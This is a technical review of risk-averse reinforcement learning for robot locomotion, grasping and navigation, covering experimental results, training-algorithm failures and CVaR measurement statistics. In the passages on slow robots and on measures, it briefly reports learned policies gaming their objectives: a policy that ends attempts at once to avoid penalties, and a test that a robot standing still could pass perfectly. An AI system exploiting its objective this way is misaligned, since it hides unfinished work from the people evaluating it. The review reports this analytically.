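The paper reports 15 runs per policy on each terrain, although rates such as 55% and 70% don't correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 15. If 15 is right, $\alpha = 0.25$ led PPO by 2.4 standard errors on the ramp, and $\alpha = 0.05$ led it by 1.9 on the turf. The researchers trained ten policies per risk level for the simulations but describe only one per level on the robot, so part of each lead could come from a good or bad training run.

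The ramp result reverses the order found in simulation, where PPO did best on a 20-degree incline. On the real ramp, PPO sometimes lost its balance after an unexpected contact. The simulated slope was a poor substitute because a real ramp also involves sensor errors and outside forces.

### Steps that the robot refuses to climb

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained one policy network that takes the degree of risk aversion as an input, so an operator can make the robot more cautious or more daring while it walks. This input controls a Wang transform, the rank-based weighting that RAMU also uses.

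The researchers commanded ANYmal, another four-legged robot, to walk up steps of two heights in a total of 45 trials. A refusal is a trial in which the robot did not try to climb.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: succeeded | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
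| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages, which imply eight attempts per setting at the lower step and seven at the higher one. The paper's text reverses the two numbers.

In this test, risk aversion protected the robot but didn't make it better at climbing. The risk-averse setting reduced failed attempts from 13 to 5, mainly because the robot refused to climb eight times. It raised successes only from one to two, whereas the risk-seeking setting achieved five.

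All three settings used the same network and randomised training, so the comparison is well matched in those respects. However, the researchers did not run a separately trained risk-neutral policy on the robot. They did train one in simulation, where its return was almost the same as PPO's (27.6 against 27.9).

### Heavy loads in simulation and snapshots from a robot

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a large advantage for a risk-averse policy when the robot's mass changes. Its method, RALL, trains for CVaR at level 0.5. During training, the robot's mass varied by −0.5 to +1.0 kg. In the simulated tests, the robot carried either a ball of about 2 kg that rolled around in a container or a robot arm of about 4.5 kg. The table shows how long the robot stayed up on flat ground when nothing pushed it, as a share of the full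 episode. RMA estimates the environment's properties while the robot walks.

| Load | PPO | PPO with wider randomisation | RMA | RALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Arm held still | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Moving arm | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

PPO in the first column had the same randomisation ranges as RALL, so this is evidence that RALL extrapolates better to heavier loads. Its advantage was smaller on rough ground, where the robot with the still arm lasted 0.38 of the episode with RALL and 0.16 with PPO.

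The source of the advantage is less clear. Shi and colleagues gave the critic bad outcomes to learn from by adding large penalties for tilting too far or moving a joint too violently, but applied them with a probability of only one in 10,000 per step. Even a robot that exceeded all five limits at every step would lose an average of 0.047 per step, compared with up to 5.5 gained for following commands. CVaR at level 0.5 can at most double the weight of these penalties, so they can hardly explain such large differences. The policy may have learned caution from falls and pushes in training, or the change of critic may have helped. Testing the same critic at $\alpha = 1$ would separate these explanations, but the load tests don't include that version.

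The paper demonstrates a real Aliengo robot recovering from a push and a missed step, but it reports no trial counts or comparison with a risk-neutral policy for these tests.

### Grasping and driving without a simulator shift

Grasping experiments offer far more trials. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Bodnar, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports a total of 210 grasps per policy across seven robot arms. The researchers trained the policies on about 560,000 recorded episodes from real robots, so the results don't measure transfer from a simulator.

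| Policy | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| QT-Opt, which predicts only the average return | 70.0% |
| Return distribution, risk-neutral | 82.0% |
| Return distribution, CVaR at level 0.4 | 85.2% |
| Return distribution, risk-averse Wang transform | 87.6% |
| Return distribution, risk-seeking Wang transform | 78.1% |

Learning the distribution of returns accounts for 12 of the 17.6 percentage points in grasp success between QT-Opt and the best policy. Risk aversion adds the remaining 5.6, which is about 1.6 standard errors if the grasps are independent. The three risk-averse policies tested broke one gripper finger between them. Two risk-neutral policies that also learned the distribution broke four, as did the risk-seeking policy. Bodnar and colleagues caution that these counts are too small for a firm conclusion.

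A distributional critic can help even without a risk measure. *HiLo* (2025) reports that training a humanoid robot converged 2.5 times faster than with PPO when only the critic was changed to a distributional one. Comparing plain PPO with risk-averse training that uses such a critic therefore changes both the critic and the risk measure.

Caution can also help a robot that learns directly on hardware. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a small off-road car in the real world to optimize CVaR, using an ensemble of critics to capture uncertainty about unfamiliar situations. The car began with a narrow range of actions, which widened as the critics predicted with more certainty that faster driving was safe. It reached speeds more than 10% higher and had less than half as many failures during training. The car trained in the environment where it drove, so this result concerns safer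 learning rather than transfer.

### Drones and mobile robots

Methods in drone studies often adjust the level of caution during flight. The review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) describes ART-IQN, a method for very small drones that estimates uncertainty and uses it to set the CVaR level. The drone flies fast in open space and carefully among obstacles, and it succeeds more often than static baseline policies. This is stronger evidence for adapting the level of caution than for any fixed level.

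Strong caution was less useful in the simulated boat tests of *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026). Training with varied risk preferences improved success and safety at every tested setting except CVaR at level 0.25, a strongly cautious setting. The researchers attribute this to CVaR discarding three quarters of predicted returns at that level.

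Evidence from real navigation robots is mostly demonstrations. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) reports better performance than its baselines and includes a demonstration on a real robot. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) shows snapshots of real drone flights, but "risk" in that paper means a map of likely collisions rather than low returns.

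### Crowded scenes instead of changed physics

A robot may also face a busier environment than it trained in, even if its own physics stays the same. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross a 12-by-12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles, then tested it with 30.

Their method puts a safety layer between the policy and the motors. For each nearby obstacle, the layer computes a safety value that is low when the robot is close to the obstacle and approaching it quickly. The obstacle's next movement is uncertain, so this value has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For a bell-shaped distribution, the layer requires its CVaR to be at least zero:

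$$\mu - \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma \ge 0.$$

$\sigma$ has the same factor as in Wang and Zhou's formula, so a lower $\alpha$ requires a larger mean. The layer then selects the permitted command closest to the policy's proposed command. The policy also outputs the risk level and an extra safety distance for each obstacle. The whole system is trained together. The training objective is still the average return, so CVaR applies to the obstacles' movements and not to the return.

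The table gives the results with 30 obstacles. The time is the average over successful runs only.

| Method | Success | Collision | Out of time | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0% | 5.85 |
| The same policy with a safety filter added after training | 48.2% | 51.8% | 0% | 6.33 |
| DiffCVaR | 88.2% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 16.25 |

Adding a filter after training accounts for only 5.8 of the 45.8 percentage points between standard learning and DiffCVaR. The other 40 points reflect a mixture of causes, which the researchers separated only for scenes with 20 obstacles:

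| Version, with 20 obstacles | Success | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 6.17 |
| Graph-based network, no safety layer | 80.4% | 6.36 |
| Safety layer with fixed risk level and distance | 84.8% | 12.82 |
| Adaptive risk level, fixed distance | 85.4% | 13.01 |
| Fixed risk level, adaptive distance | 92.0% | 13.00 |
| Both adaptive (DiffCVaR) | 97.0% | 14.42 |

The largest gain, 22 points, is between two versions without a safety layer, and it apparently comes mostly from the better version's network, which represents the robot and the obstacles as linked points. The fixed safety layer adds 4.4 points. Adapting the risk level adds 0.6 points when the safety distance is fixed and 5.0 when it is adaptive. If the pattern is similar with 30 obstacles, risk adaptation explains only a small part of the gap there. The first row comes from a separate comparison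 in the paper, in which DiffCVaR also succeeds in 97.0% of runs but takes only 6.86 seconds, so the two sets of results may not match exactly.

DiffCVaR also has information that a robot with an unknown mass would lack. Its safety layer receives the distribution of the obstacles' movements from the simulator, and its policy observes each obstacle's size, so it can respond at once when the obstacles are larger than in training. In a test with larger obstacles, it succeeded in 95.2% of runs, compared with 49.6% for standard learning.

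Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the robot stays safe. With the risk budget in these experiments, the bound is only about 0.8 per step. Over 100 steps, or ten seconds, it falls to $0.8^{100}$, which is practically zero. The main evidence for the method is therefore its measured success rates.

### Slow robots and unfinished tasks

With 30 obstacles, DiffCVaR's successful runs took 2.8 times as long as those of standard learning. Some of that difference could arise because DiffCVaR also completes harder runs, which may take longer, but the tests with 20 obstacles show that this isn't the whole explanation. There, the fixed safety layer doubled the average time while raising the success rate by only 4.4 points. The extra successes would have to last about 130 seconds each to cause this increase alone. Wang and colleagues list the times, but their discussion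 of the changed scenes doesn't mention the slowdown.

The Go2 study reports the drawbacks of risk aversion in more detail. On flat ground, where no policy failed, the policy with $\alpha = 0.05$ took 50% longer than PPO. It also failed to climb the ramp in 30% of runs, which accounted for two thirds of its failures there. At full commanded speed, it sometimes stood still on the ramp or with a foot caught in a hidden cone. If the reported ramp times cover all attempts, total walking time per successful crossing was about 18 seconds with moderate caution ($\alpha = 0.25$), 25 with PPO and 35 with strong caution ($\alpha = 0.05$).

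Schneider and colleagues report similar behaviour on a simulated obstacle course. The risk-averse robot descended steep stairs safely every time, but would not climb a barrier or enter a deep pit on the shortest route. The cautious grasping policies often kept searching for a better position above a paper cup sleeve without trying to pick it up. In simulation, the policy with CVaR at level 0.25 sometimes learned to end an attempt immediately, which avoided any penalty.

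Some measures don't capture this drawback. Shi and colleagues say they value staying upright above following the commanded speed. But their load tests report only the time until a fall, so a robot that stood still could get a perfect score.

A measure based on reward can have the opposite bias. The Go2 researchers also let a program choose among the three policies during operation, based on the reward each collected. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO for flat ground and $\alpha = 0.25$ for the ramp. On the turf, it rejected $\alpha = 0.05$, the policy that had stayed upright most often, because that policy moved too slowly to earn much reward. The researchers acknowledge that their program overlooks the risk of falling when a safer policy earns less reward.

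## Effects of the training algorithm that look like effects of risk aversion

If a robot trained with a risk-averse objective does not climb a ramp, that may be the best policy under the objective, or training may have missed a better one. The objective, such as CVaR at level 0.1, defines which policy is best, but the training algorithm can stop far short of finding it. Experiments test only the policy that the algorithm produced. A risk-averse policy may therefore perform badly because the algorithm searched poorly, or perform well because the algorithm searched better than the one used for the risk-neutral policy.

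### Learning only from the worst episodes

The standard algorithm for CVaR is a policy gradient. It runs $N$ episodes, estimates the $\alpha$-quantile $\hat q$ of their returns, and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the direction that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely. Episodes with returns above the quantile drop out. With the 24 of 240 episodes that EPOpt keeps at level 0.1, an average is about three times as noisy as with the full batch. The factor $R_i - \hat q$ is also never positive, so the update makes the actions of bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces those of a good one.

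*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls the resulting problem "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a small maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a maximum loss of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present with probability 0.2 and takes a random number of points, 32 on average. Crossing the zone loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard, fewer than the detour's extra steps would lose, so the short path has the best average return, while the long path has the best CVaR at level 0.05.

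Each update used the worst 20 of 400 episodes. Early in training, about 70% of episodes took the short path and 10% the long one. The CVaR algorithm learned to avoid the guard, and after about 15 updates up to half of the episodes reached the target by the long path. None of these long-path episodes was ever among the worst 20. Soon, in most batches, the agent met neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst 20 episodes, and all 20 had a return of exactly −32. $R_i - \hat q$ was then zero for all of them, so the policy could not learn from those batches.

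A larger batch doesn't solve this. If a share $b > \alpha$ of the policy's episodes tie for the lowest return, the probability that training escapes within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}.$$

With 400 episodes per batch, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $b = 0.25$, this is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

| Method | Average return | CVaR at level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
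| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR with a distributional critic | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, the method of Greenberg and colleagues | 2 | −7 |

The two methods in the middle never reached the target, though their better CVaR and worse average look like the usual effects of risk aversion. They would also look perfectly robust if the guard raised the fee, because a policy that never meets the guard never pays it. CeSoR's result shows that a risk-averse policy in this maze needed to give up only 2 points of average return.

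### Softer risk levels and harder conditions

One of CeSoR's two changes to the CVaR policy gradient is to start with $\alpha = 1$ and lower it steadily until it reaches the target after 80% of training. This lets the policy learn from good episodes at first. In the maze, where training took 250 updates, $\alpha$ was about 0.53 after 100 updates and 0.05 from update 200 onwards.

CeSoR also samples difficult conditions more often, which requires some control over the simulator. In the maze, it adjusts the guard's probability and average fee after each batch to match the episodes with low returns. It weights each episode by how likely its conditions were originally, divided by how likely they are now, so that it still optimizes for the original maze. A fifth of the episodes still come from the original conditions.

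Neither change was enough alone. With only the harder conditions, training got stuck in the same way as before. When only the risk level was softened, the policy learned the short path, and by the time the level was low enough for the guard to matter, it no longer tried the long one. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy had the same drawback.

In another test, a program rented servers for a service whose demand peaked in about one episode in 72. The risk-neutral policy normally kept four servers running and CeSoR five, and both added more during a peak. The CVaR policy gradient kept eight running at all times. CeSoR's costs were 33% lower than the CVaR policy gradient's on average and 17% lower in the worst 1% of episodes, so much of the policy gradient's apparent caution was a mistake even when judged by CVaR. In a driving task, the CVaR policy gradient had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral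 method. Greenberg and colleagues did not test any of these policies under changed parameters.

EPOpt also starts with a softer risk level, but it switches abruptly from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.1$. Rajeswaran and colleagues added the warm-up at $\alpha = 1$ because a low $\alpha$ from the start made learning unstable, probably because punishing bad episodes limits the exploration needed to find good ones. In the 100 rounds after the switch, the policy learned from only 2,400 of the 24,000 episodes collected. The published EPOpt hopper policy was therefore trained with domain randomisation and then on a fairly small number of bad episodes. If the most cautious behaviour is very different from the best risk-neutral behaviour, this schedule may miss it, as the softer risk level alone did in the maze. EPOpt also depends on the baseline that it subtracts from the returns. When Rajeswaran and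 colleagues removed the baseline at the switch, performance dropped very quickly.

Packer and colleagues found that EPOpt failed with A2C even at the default parameters, so this failure is also a training problem. Discarded episodes can't fully explain it, because EPOpt discarded none during its long warm-up. A likely cause is that EPOpt made too few updates. It updated once per 100 episodes, or 150 times in total, while plain A2C collected only 5 to 15 steps for each update. Rare updates hurt PPO less because it takes several gradient steps on each batch.

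With PPO, EPOpt improved both interpolation and extrapolation only on the three tasks with continuous actions, and Packer and colleagues conclude that continuous actions are important for its success. Tied returns are another possible reason. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, which have discrete actions, each step gives a reward of −1, so all episodes that reach the time limit have the same return.

### Return capping

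Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but count any return above a cap $C$ as $C$. The algorithm then maximises an ordinary average:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\min(R, C)\big].$$

They prove that this produces the policy with the best CVaR if $C$ equals that policy's value at risk. The worst share $\alpha$ of episodes can contribute at most $\alpha$ times the best possible CVaR, and the rest at most $(1-\alpha)C$. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits.

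For the delivery robot at level 0.2, the right cap is 8, which is the safe route's value at risk. The safe route then scores 8 and the risky one $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$. With a cap of 10, the risky route scores 9, so training favors it, as risk-neutral training does. With a cap of 0, both routes score 0, so training has no basis for choosing between them.

The right cap depends on the policy that training is supposed to find, so the algorithm has to estimate the cap. It gradually moves $C$ towards the current policy's value at risk, but never below a set minimum, such as slightly more than the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. Mead and colleagues tested the method in a harder version of the guarded maze, where the total penalty for extra steps is not limited to 32. The table shows the final results of six training runs per method at level 0.05. "CVaR-PPO" means PPO updated only on the worst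 episodes, which is close to EPOpt's procedure.

| Method | Safe long path | Risky short path | Target not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All three methods had the same objective, so these differences come from the algorithms. In a simpler version of the maze, CVaR-PPO always found the safe path too, but return capping needed about half as many environment steps. In a route-planning task the two performed similarly, except that two of eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the goal. The paper's main plot excludes these two runs, which are shown in an appendix. Including them makes CVaR-PPO's average much worse.

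### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles to write the same objective in two ways at once:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{u \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\big].$$

The CVaR term and the quantile term are equal, so the weight $\omega$ changes how the policy learns but not which policy is best. The CVaR term uses the gradient from the worst episodes. A critic for the quantile term learns the quantiles of future return step by step from all episodes.

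In its simplest form, the quantile method gives an action a credit of $u - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the outcome falls below the critic's current estimate of the $u$-quantile. If $u = 0.1$ and $p = 0.04$, the credit is 0.06 and the action becomes more likely. After each reward, the algorithm calculates how much return is still needed and finds the matching quantile level for the next step. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates always converge to the best policy.

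They compared the methods on a maze at CVaR level 0.1, and on a lunar lander and a balancing pendulum at level 0.2, with ten training runs each. Each update used 20 episodes, so the plain CVaR gradient learned from only two of them in the maze and four in the other tasks. In the maze, the plain gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high returns there but did not always find the safe path, whereas the new method quickly settled on that path. On the lander, only the new method came close to always landing on the side without random rewards.

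The maze comparison may be unfair to return capping. Luo and Delage apparently set its cap to the theoretically correct value, which they could calculate for this maze. Mead and colleagues had found that lower minimum caps worked better in their mazes, because with a high cap the policy settled on the short path before it discovered the long one.

Neither paper tests its policies under changed simulator parameters. Both methods find cautious policies more reliably in the training environment, but this doesn't show that those policies can handle a heavier torso. The results do suggest that older transfer experiments may underestimate how well CVaR works as an objective if their algorithms discarded most episodes.

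### When the risk-averse method simply learns better

When a risk-averse policy outperforms a risk-neutral one after the simulator's parameters change, its lead may come from better training rather than risk aversion, and may be no larger than it was before the change. CPPO's return on the hopper was already 15% higher than PPO's before Ying and colleagues changed the mass, and the risk-averse policies of Enders and colleagues also beat the risk-neutral one on the training distribution.

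One proposed reason for better training is that the risk-averse objective reduces the noise in the policy updates. This differs from the explanation of Enders and colleagues, which concerns the variance of the returns themselves. Noorani and colleagues start from the exponential weight in their version of REINFORCE. For a future reward $R$, it expands to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}e^{\beta R} = R + \frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{\beta R^2}{2} + \cdots$$

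They interpret everything after $R$ as a built-in baseline. Subtracting a baseline makes updates less noisy because an action then gets credit only for doing better than expected. But a true baseline can't depend on the result of the action. The constant $1/\beta$ meets this condition, but the $R^2$ term depends on the result, so it also changes the objective and introduces risk aversion.

The exponential could help by increasing the relative difference between the weights of better and worse actions. If two actions lead to future rewards of 49 and 51, plain REINFORCE gives them weights that differ by only 4%. With $\beta = -0.1$, the weights are −0.074 and −0.061, a difference of about 22%, and the relative difference is the same with $\beta = 0.1$. This fits the finding that both risk-averse and risk-seeking training learned faster on Cart Pole. An ordinary baseline of 50 would separate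 the actions even better, with weights of −1 and 1.

If noise is the main cause, an ordinary baseline should help risk-neutral REINFORCE at least as much. Noorani and colleagues tested this on Cart Pole and found no significant difference, which counts against that explanation.

The exponential can also make updates noisier. At $\beta = -0.1$, a future reward of 20 gets about 400 times the weight of a future reward of 80, so a few bad episodes can dominate an update. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) found that existing policy gradients for entropic risk have high variance and can become numerically unstable. Its algorithm normalises and clips the critic's updates to limit these problems. Whether the exponential reduces or adds noise depends on $\beta$ and on how widely the returns vary.

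Researchers could measure the noise directly by freezing a policy, drawing many batches and comparing how much the proposed updates vary, relative to their average size, under each objective. They could also give the risk-neutral method four times as many episodes per update, which halves the noise. If its training return then catches up, noise was probably the cause.

Another test would be to continue training a finished risk-averse policy with the risk-neutral objective. If the risk-averse phase only helped the algorithm find a good solution, the policy should keep its advantage under changed parameters. If the advantage came from risk-averse behavior, it should shrink as the additional training reduces the policy's safety margins.

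### Controls that separate the explanations

Both methods should get the same number of simulator steps, including those in discarded episodes, as in Mead and colleagues' comparison. For baselines that discard episodes, they tried both making the same number of updates from fewer episodes and collecting larger batches but updating less often, and used whichever worked better. On the lunar lander, return capping needed a trained risk-neutral policy to set its minimum cap, so they also plotted its results with the 400,000 steps for that policy included.

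Equal steps don't make the updates equally informative. Another control for EPOpt would be a risk-neutral policy that learns from 24 episodes picked at random from each batch of 240. It would have the same batch size and number of updates as EPOpt at $\alpha = 0.1$, so any difference would come from *which* episodes the algorithm keeps. Both could start from the same policy at the end of the warm-up, which would also remove any earlier differences between runs.

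**Equal tuning effort.** Risk-averse methods have extra hyperparameters, such as $\beta$, the cap or the schedule for $\alpha$, and each additional configuration researchers try gives them another chance of a lucky result. If five configurations are equally good and their measured returns vary by chance with a standard deviation of 300, the best of the five will look about 350 points better than a typical one. Researchers should therefore try as many configurations of the risk-neutral method as of the risk-averse one.

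Unequal tuning can also favor the risk-neutral method. Packer and colleagues searched nine combinations of settings for PPO but only three for EPOpt with PPO, and 36 for A2C but 12 for EPOpt with A2C. When choosing final policies, Greenberg and colleagues kept the risk-neutral policy with the best average return in validation episodes and the risk-averse policies with the best CVaR. This is suitable for comparing objectives, but the selection could account for part of a later difference in transfer.

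**Matched training performance.** Researchers can save policies throughout training and compare risk-averse and risk-neutral policies that have similar average returns at the default parameters. If the risk-averse policy still does better after the parameters change, a higher return at the default parameters can't be the reason. However, a policy saved early in training may be less specialised to the default simulator and transfer better for that reason. Comparing the fully trained policies as well would show whether the conclusion depends on the matching.

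CeSoR differs from the risk-neutral method in both its objective and its sampling of hard conditions. A matched control would use the same sampler and weights but keep $\alpha = 1$. Greenberg and colleagues tested CeSoR without the sampler and without the softer risk level, but they did not test this risk-neutral version.

Such a control matters because the sampler can introduce caution of its own. Suppose it raises the blockage rate on the delivery robot's risky route from 0.1 to 0.9. The correct weights are 0.11 for a blocked episode and 9 for an open one, and they bring the risky route's average back to 9. To keep training stable, CeSoR limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5. With these limits, the weighted average becomes

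$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 10}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 5} = 7.4.$$

This is below the safe route's 8, so even a risk-neutral method would choose the safe route if all its episodes came from this sampler.

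## How to measure transfer to changed parameters

The ranking of two equally well-trained policies can reverse when researchers change the measure of success, the number of training runs or the range of masses in the test. A claim that risk aversion improves transfer therefore depends on these choices.

### Absolute return, relative loss and the avoidable gap

Suppose two hopper policies are tested on a hopper with a heavier torso. Policy A's average return falls from 1,000 to 900 and policy B's from 3,000 to 2,100. A loses a smaller share of its return, but B's return is still more than twice A's. The return of a policy trained on the heavier hopper helps to explain this. Suppose that return is 2,400, and the best possible return at the default mass is 3,000.

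| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return at the default mass | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Return at the heavier mass | 900 | 2,100 |
| Relative loss | 10% | 30% |
| Gap to a policy trained at the heavier mass | 1,500 | 300 |

Let $J$ be a policy's return before the change and $J'$ its return afterwards, and let $J_*$ and $J'_*$ be the best possible returns in the two cases. Then

$$J - J' = (J_* - J'_*) + (J'_* - J') - (J_* - J).$$

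The first bracket is the loss that retraining could not avoid, here 600. The second is the avoidable gap to the best return after the change, and the last is the gap before the change. B loses 600 + 300 − 0 = 900, and A loses 600 + 1,500 − 2,000 = 100. A's loss is small only because A was already 2,000 below the best return at the default mass.

Someone choosing a policy for the heavier hopper should compare absolute returns at that mass. Relative loss is more useful for comparing how different changes affect the same policy. For example, Chen and colleagues tested a policy that controls two robot arms from camera images. It kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

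The avoidable gap depends on how well the reference policy was trained. Enders and colleagues use a scale on which a greedy rule scores 0% and the reference policy scores 100%. They note that advanced algorithms usually beat greedy ones by only a few percentage points, so small errors in the reference can change scores a lot. If the greedy rule earns 1,000 and the reference 1,050, a policy that earns 1,026 scores 52%. If an unlucky training run lowers the reference to 1,040, the same policy scores 65%.

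Fixed reference points avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues rescale each task's returns using two fixed returns, which are the same for every method and every parameter change. On the hopper, a return of −20 scores 0 and a return of 3,234 scores 100. Rescaling doesn't affect the ranking on a single task, but it determines how much each task counts in an average over several tasks. It also doesn't measure how much of a drop was avoidable.

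### Averages, tails and success rates

In the EPOpt experiments, risk aversion slightly lowered the hopper's average return but more than doubled the 10th percentile of its returns. Which method looked better would therefore have depended on which number was reported. Researchers should report both, and measure CVaR at the same level for every policy, even if the policies were trained at different levels.

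The same behavior can also earn a different reward when a parameter changes. Suppose a heavier hopper needs 20% more torque to make the same movements, and the reward includes a penalty proportional to the square of the torque. The penalty then grows by 44%, even if the hopper covers the same distance and never falls. Packer and colleagues measured success rates partly for this reason. They also point out that two versions of a task such as HalfCheetah can have different reward functions hidden in their code.

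A success rate needs a threshold, and it does not measure differences among the runs on either side of it. A hopper that falls just short of the threshold, at 19 metres, counts the same as one that falls at the start, and two policies that always succeed may differ in speed or effort. Changing a parameter can also change the goal. In Packer and colleagues' Acrobot task, the free end has to rise one link length above the bar, so varying the link length also varies the required height.

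Because a robot can avoid accidents by refusing a task, a measure of failure should count both accidents and unfinished tasks. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. In one navigation task, a policy trained with PPO always reached the goal but exceeded the budget in 10.6% of episodes. A policy trained with a version of PPO that limits safety costs exceeded the budget in 2.0% of episodes but missed the goal in 5.8%. The combined failure rates were therefore 10.6% and 7.8%, so the more cautious policy was still better, but by much less than the safety figures alone suggest.

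### How many episodes the worst tenth needs

With 100 test episodes, CVaR at level 0.1 is estimated by averaging only the ten lowest returns. Suppose a hopper earns 500 in the 5% of episodes when it falls and 3,000 in all others. Falls make up half of the worst tenth of episodes, so the true CVaR is 1,750. In a sample of 100 episodes, each of the first ten falls lowers the estimate by 250. About one sample in eight has at most two falls, which gives an estimate of 2,500 or more, and about one in eight has at least eight, which gives 1,000 or less, so two identical policies can easily appear to differ by 1,000 points.

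For a large number of episodes $n$, the standard error of CVaR is approximately

$$\frac{s}{\alpha\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s = \mathrm{SD}\big[\max(q - R,\,0)\big],$$

where SD is the standard deviation and $q$ is the value at risk, here 3,000. Returns above $q$ count as zero, so $s$ measures only the spread caused by bad episodes. For this hopper $s$ is 545, which gives a standard error of 545 for CVaR from 100 episodes. The standard error of the average return is only 54.5.

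A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The quick method is to extend the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Another common method is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the recorded episodes, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies among them. Both can fail when the sample contains no bad episodes. If the hopper falls in 1% of episodes, 37% of samples of 100 contain no falls. The estimated CVaR is then 3,000, with an interval of zero width, although the true value is 2,750.

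A more careful method, based on theorems that Thomas and Learned-Miller published in 2019, allows for outcomes the sample missed. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) restates the theorems. For each limit, the method first calculates a margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error, 0.025 on each side for a 95% interval. For the lower limit, it assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of all episodes has the worst possible return $a$, and fills the rest of the worst share $\alpha$ with the lowest returns in the sample. For the upper limit, it discards the worst share $\varepsilon$ of the sample and averages the next share $\alpha$. If $\hat q(u)$ is the sample's $u$-quantile and $\varepsilon$ is below $\alpha$, the limits are

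$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\varepsilon a + \int_0^{\alpha-\varepsilon}\hat q(u)\,du\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{\varepsilon}^{\alpha+\varepsilon}\hat q(u)\,du.$$

The table compares the two methods for samples in which exactly 5% of episodes are falls, assuming the worst possible return is 0.

| Episodes | Episodes in the worst tenth | Interval from the standard error | Interval with a guarantee |
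|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 682 to 2,818 | 0 to 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,412 to 2,088 | 462 to 2,824 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,643 to 1,857 | 1,343 to 2,090 |

With 100 episodes, $\varepsilon$ is 0.136, which exceeds 0.1, so the sample could have missed the entire worst tenth of outcomes, and the guaranteed interval covers every possible value.

The 2025 paper describes these bounds as tighter than an earlier pair by Brown. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas, 2020), a note correcting the original paper, keeps a qualification for one of the two limits, where neither version is always better and Brown's widens more slowly as $\alpha$ falls. When the measure is return rather than loss, that limit is the lower one, which is more important for safety.

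The lower limit also requires a known worst return. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) explains that bounding the error of CVaR requires an assumption, such as this one, that rules out very heavy tails. Bounds for value at risk don't need one. An extremely rare disaster can change CVaR by any amount while barely changing value at risk, which is a quantile.

A guaranteed lower limit on average reward is of little use if it assumes too wide a range of possible rewards. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting and calculated such limits. One policy had an average reward of 21.7 and a lower limit of −278. Their formula implies that they allowed for rewards spanning about 20,000 points. Their limits on failure rates are much more informative because a rate can only lie between 0 and 1. The same policy failed in 3.1% of episodes, with an upper limit of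 3.5%.

To plan a test, researchers can choose the half-width $h$ they want for the approximate interval and solve for the number of episodes:

$$n = \Big(\frac{1.96\,s}{\alpha h}\Big)^2.$$

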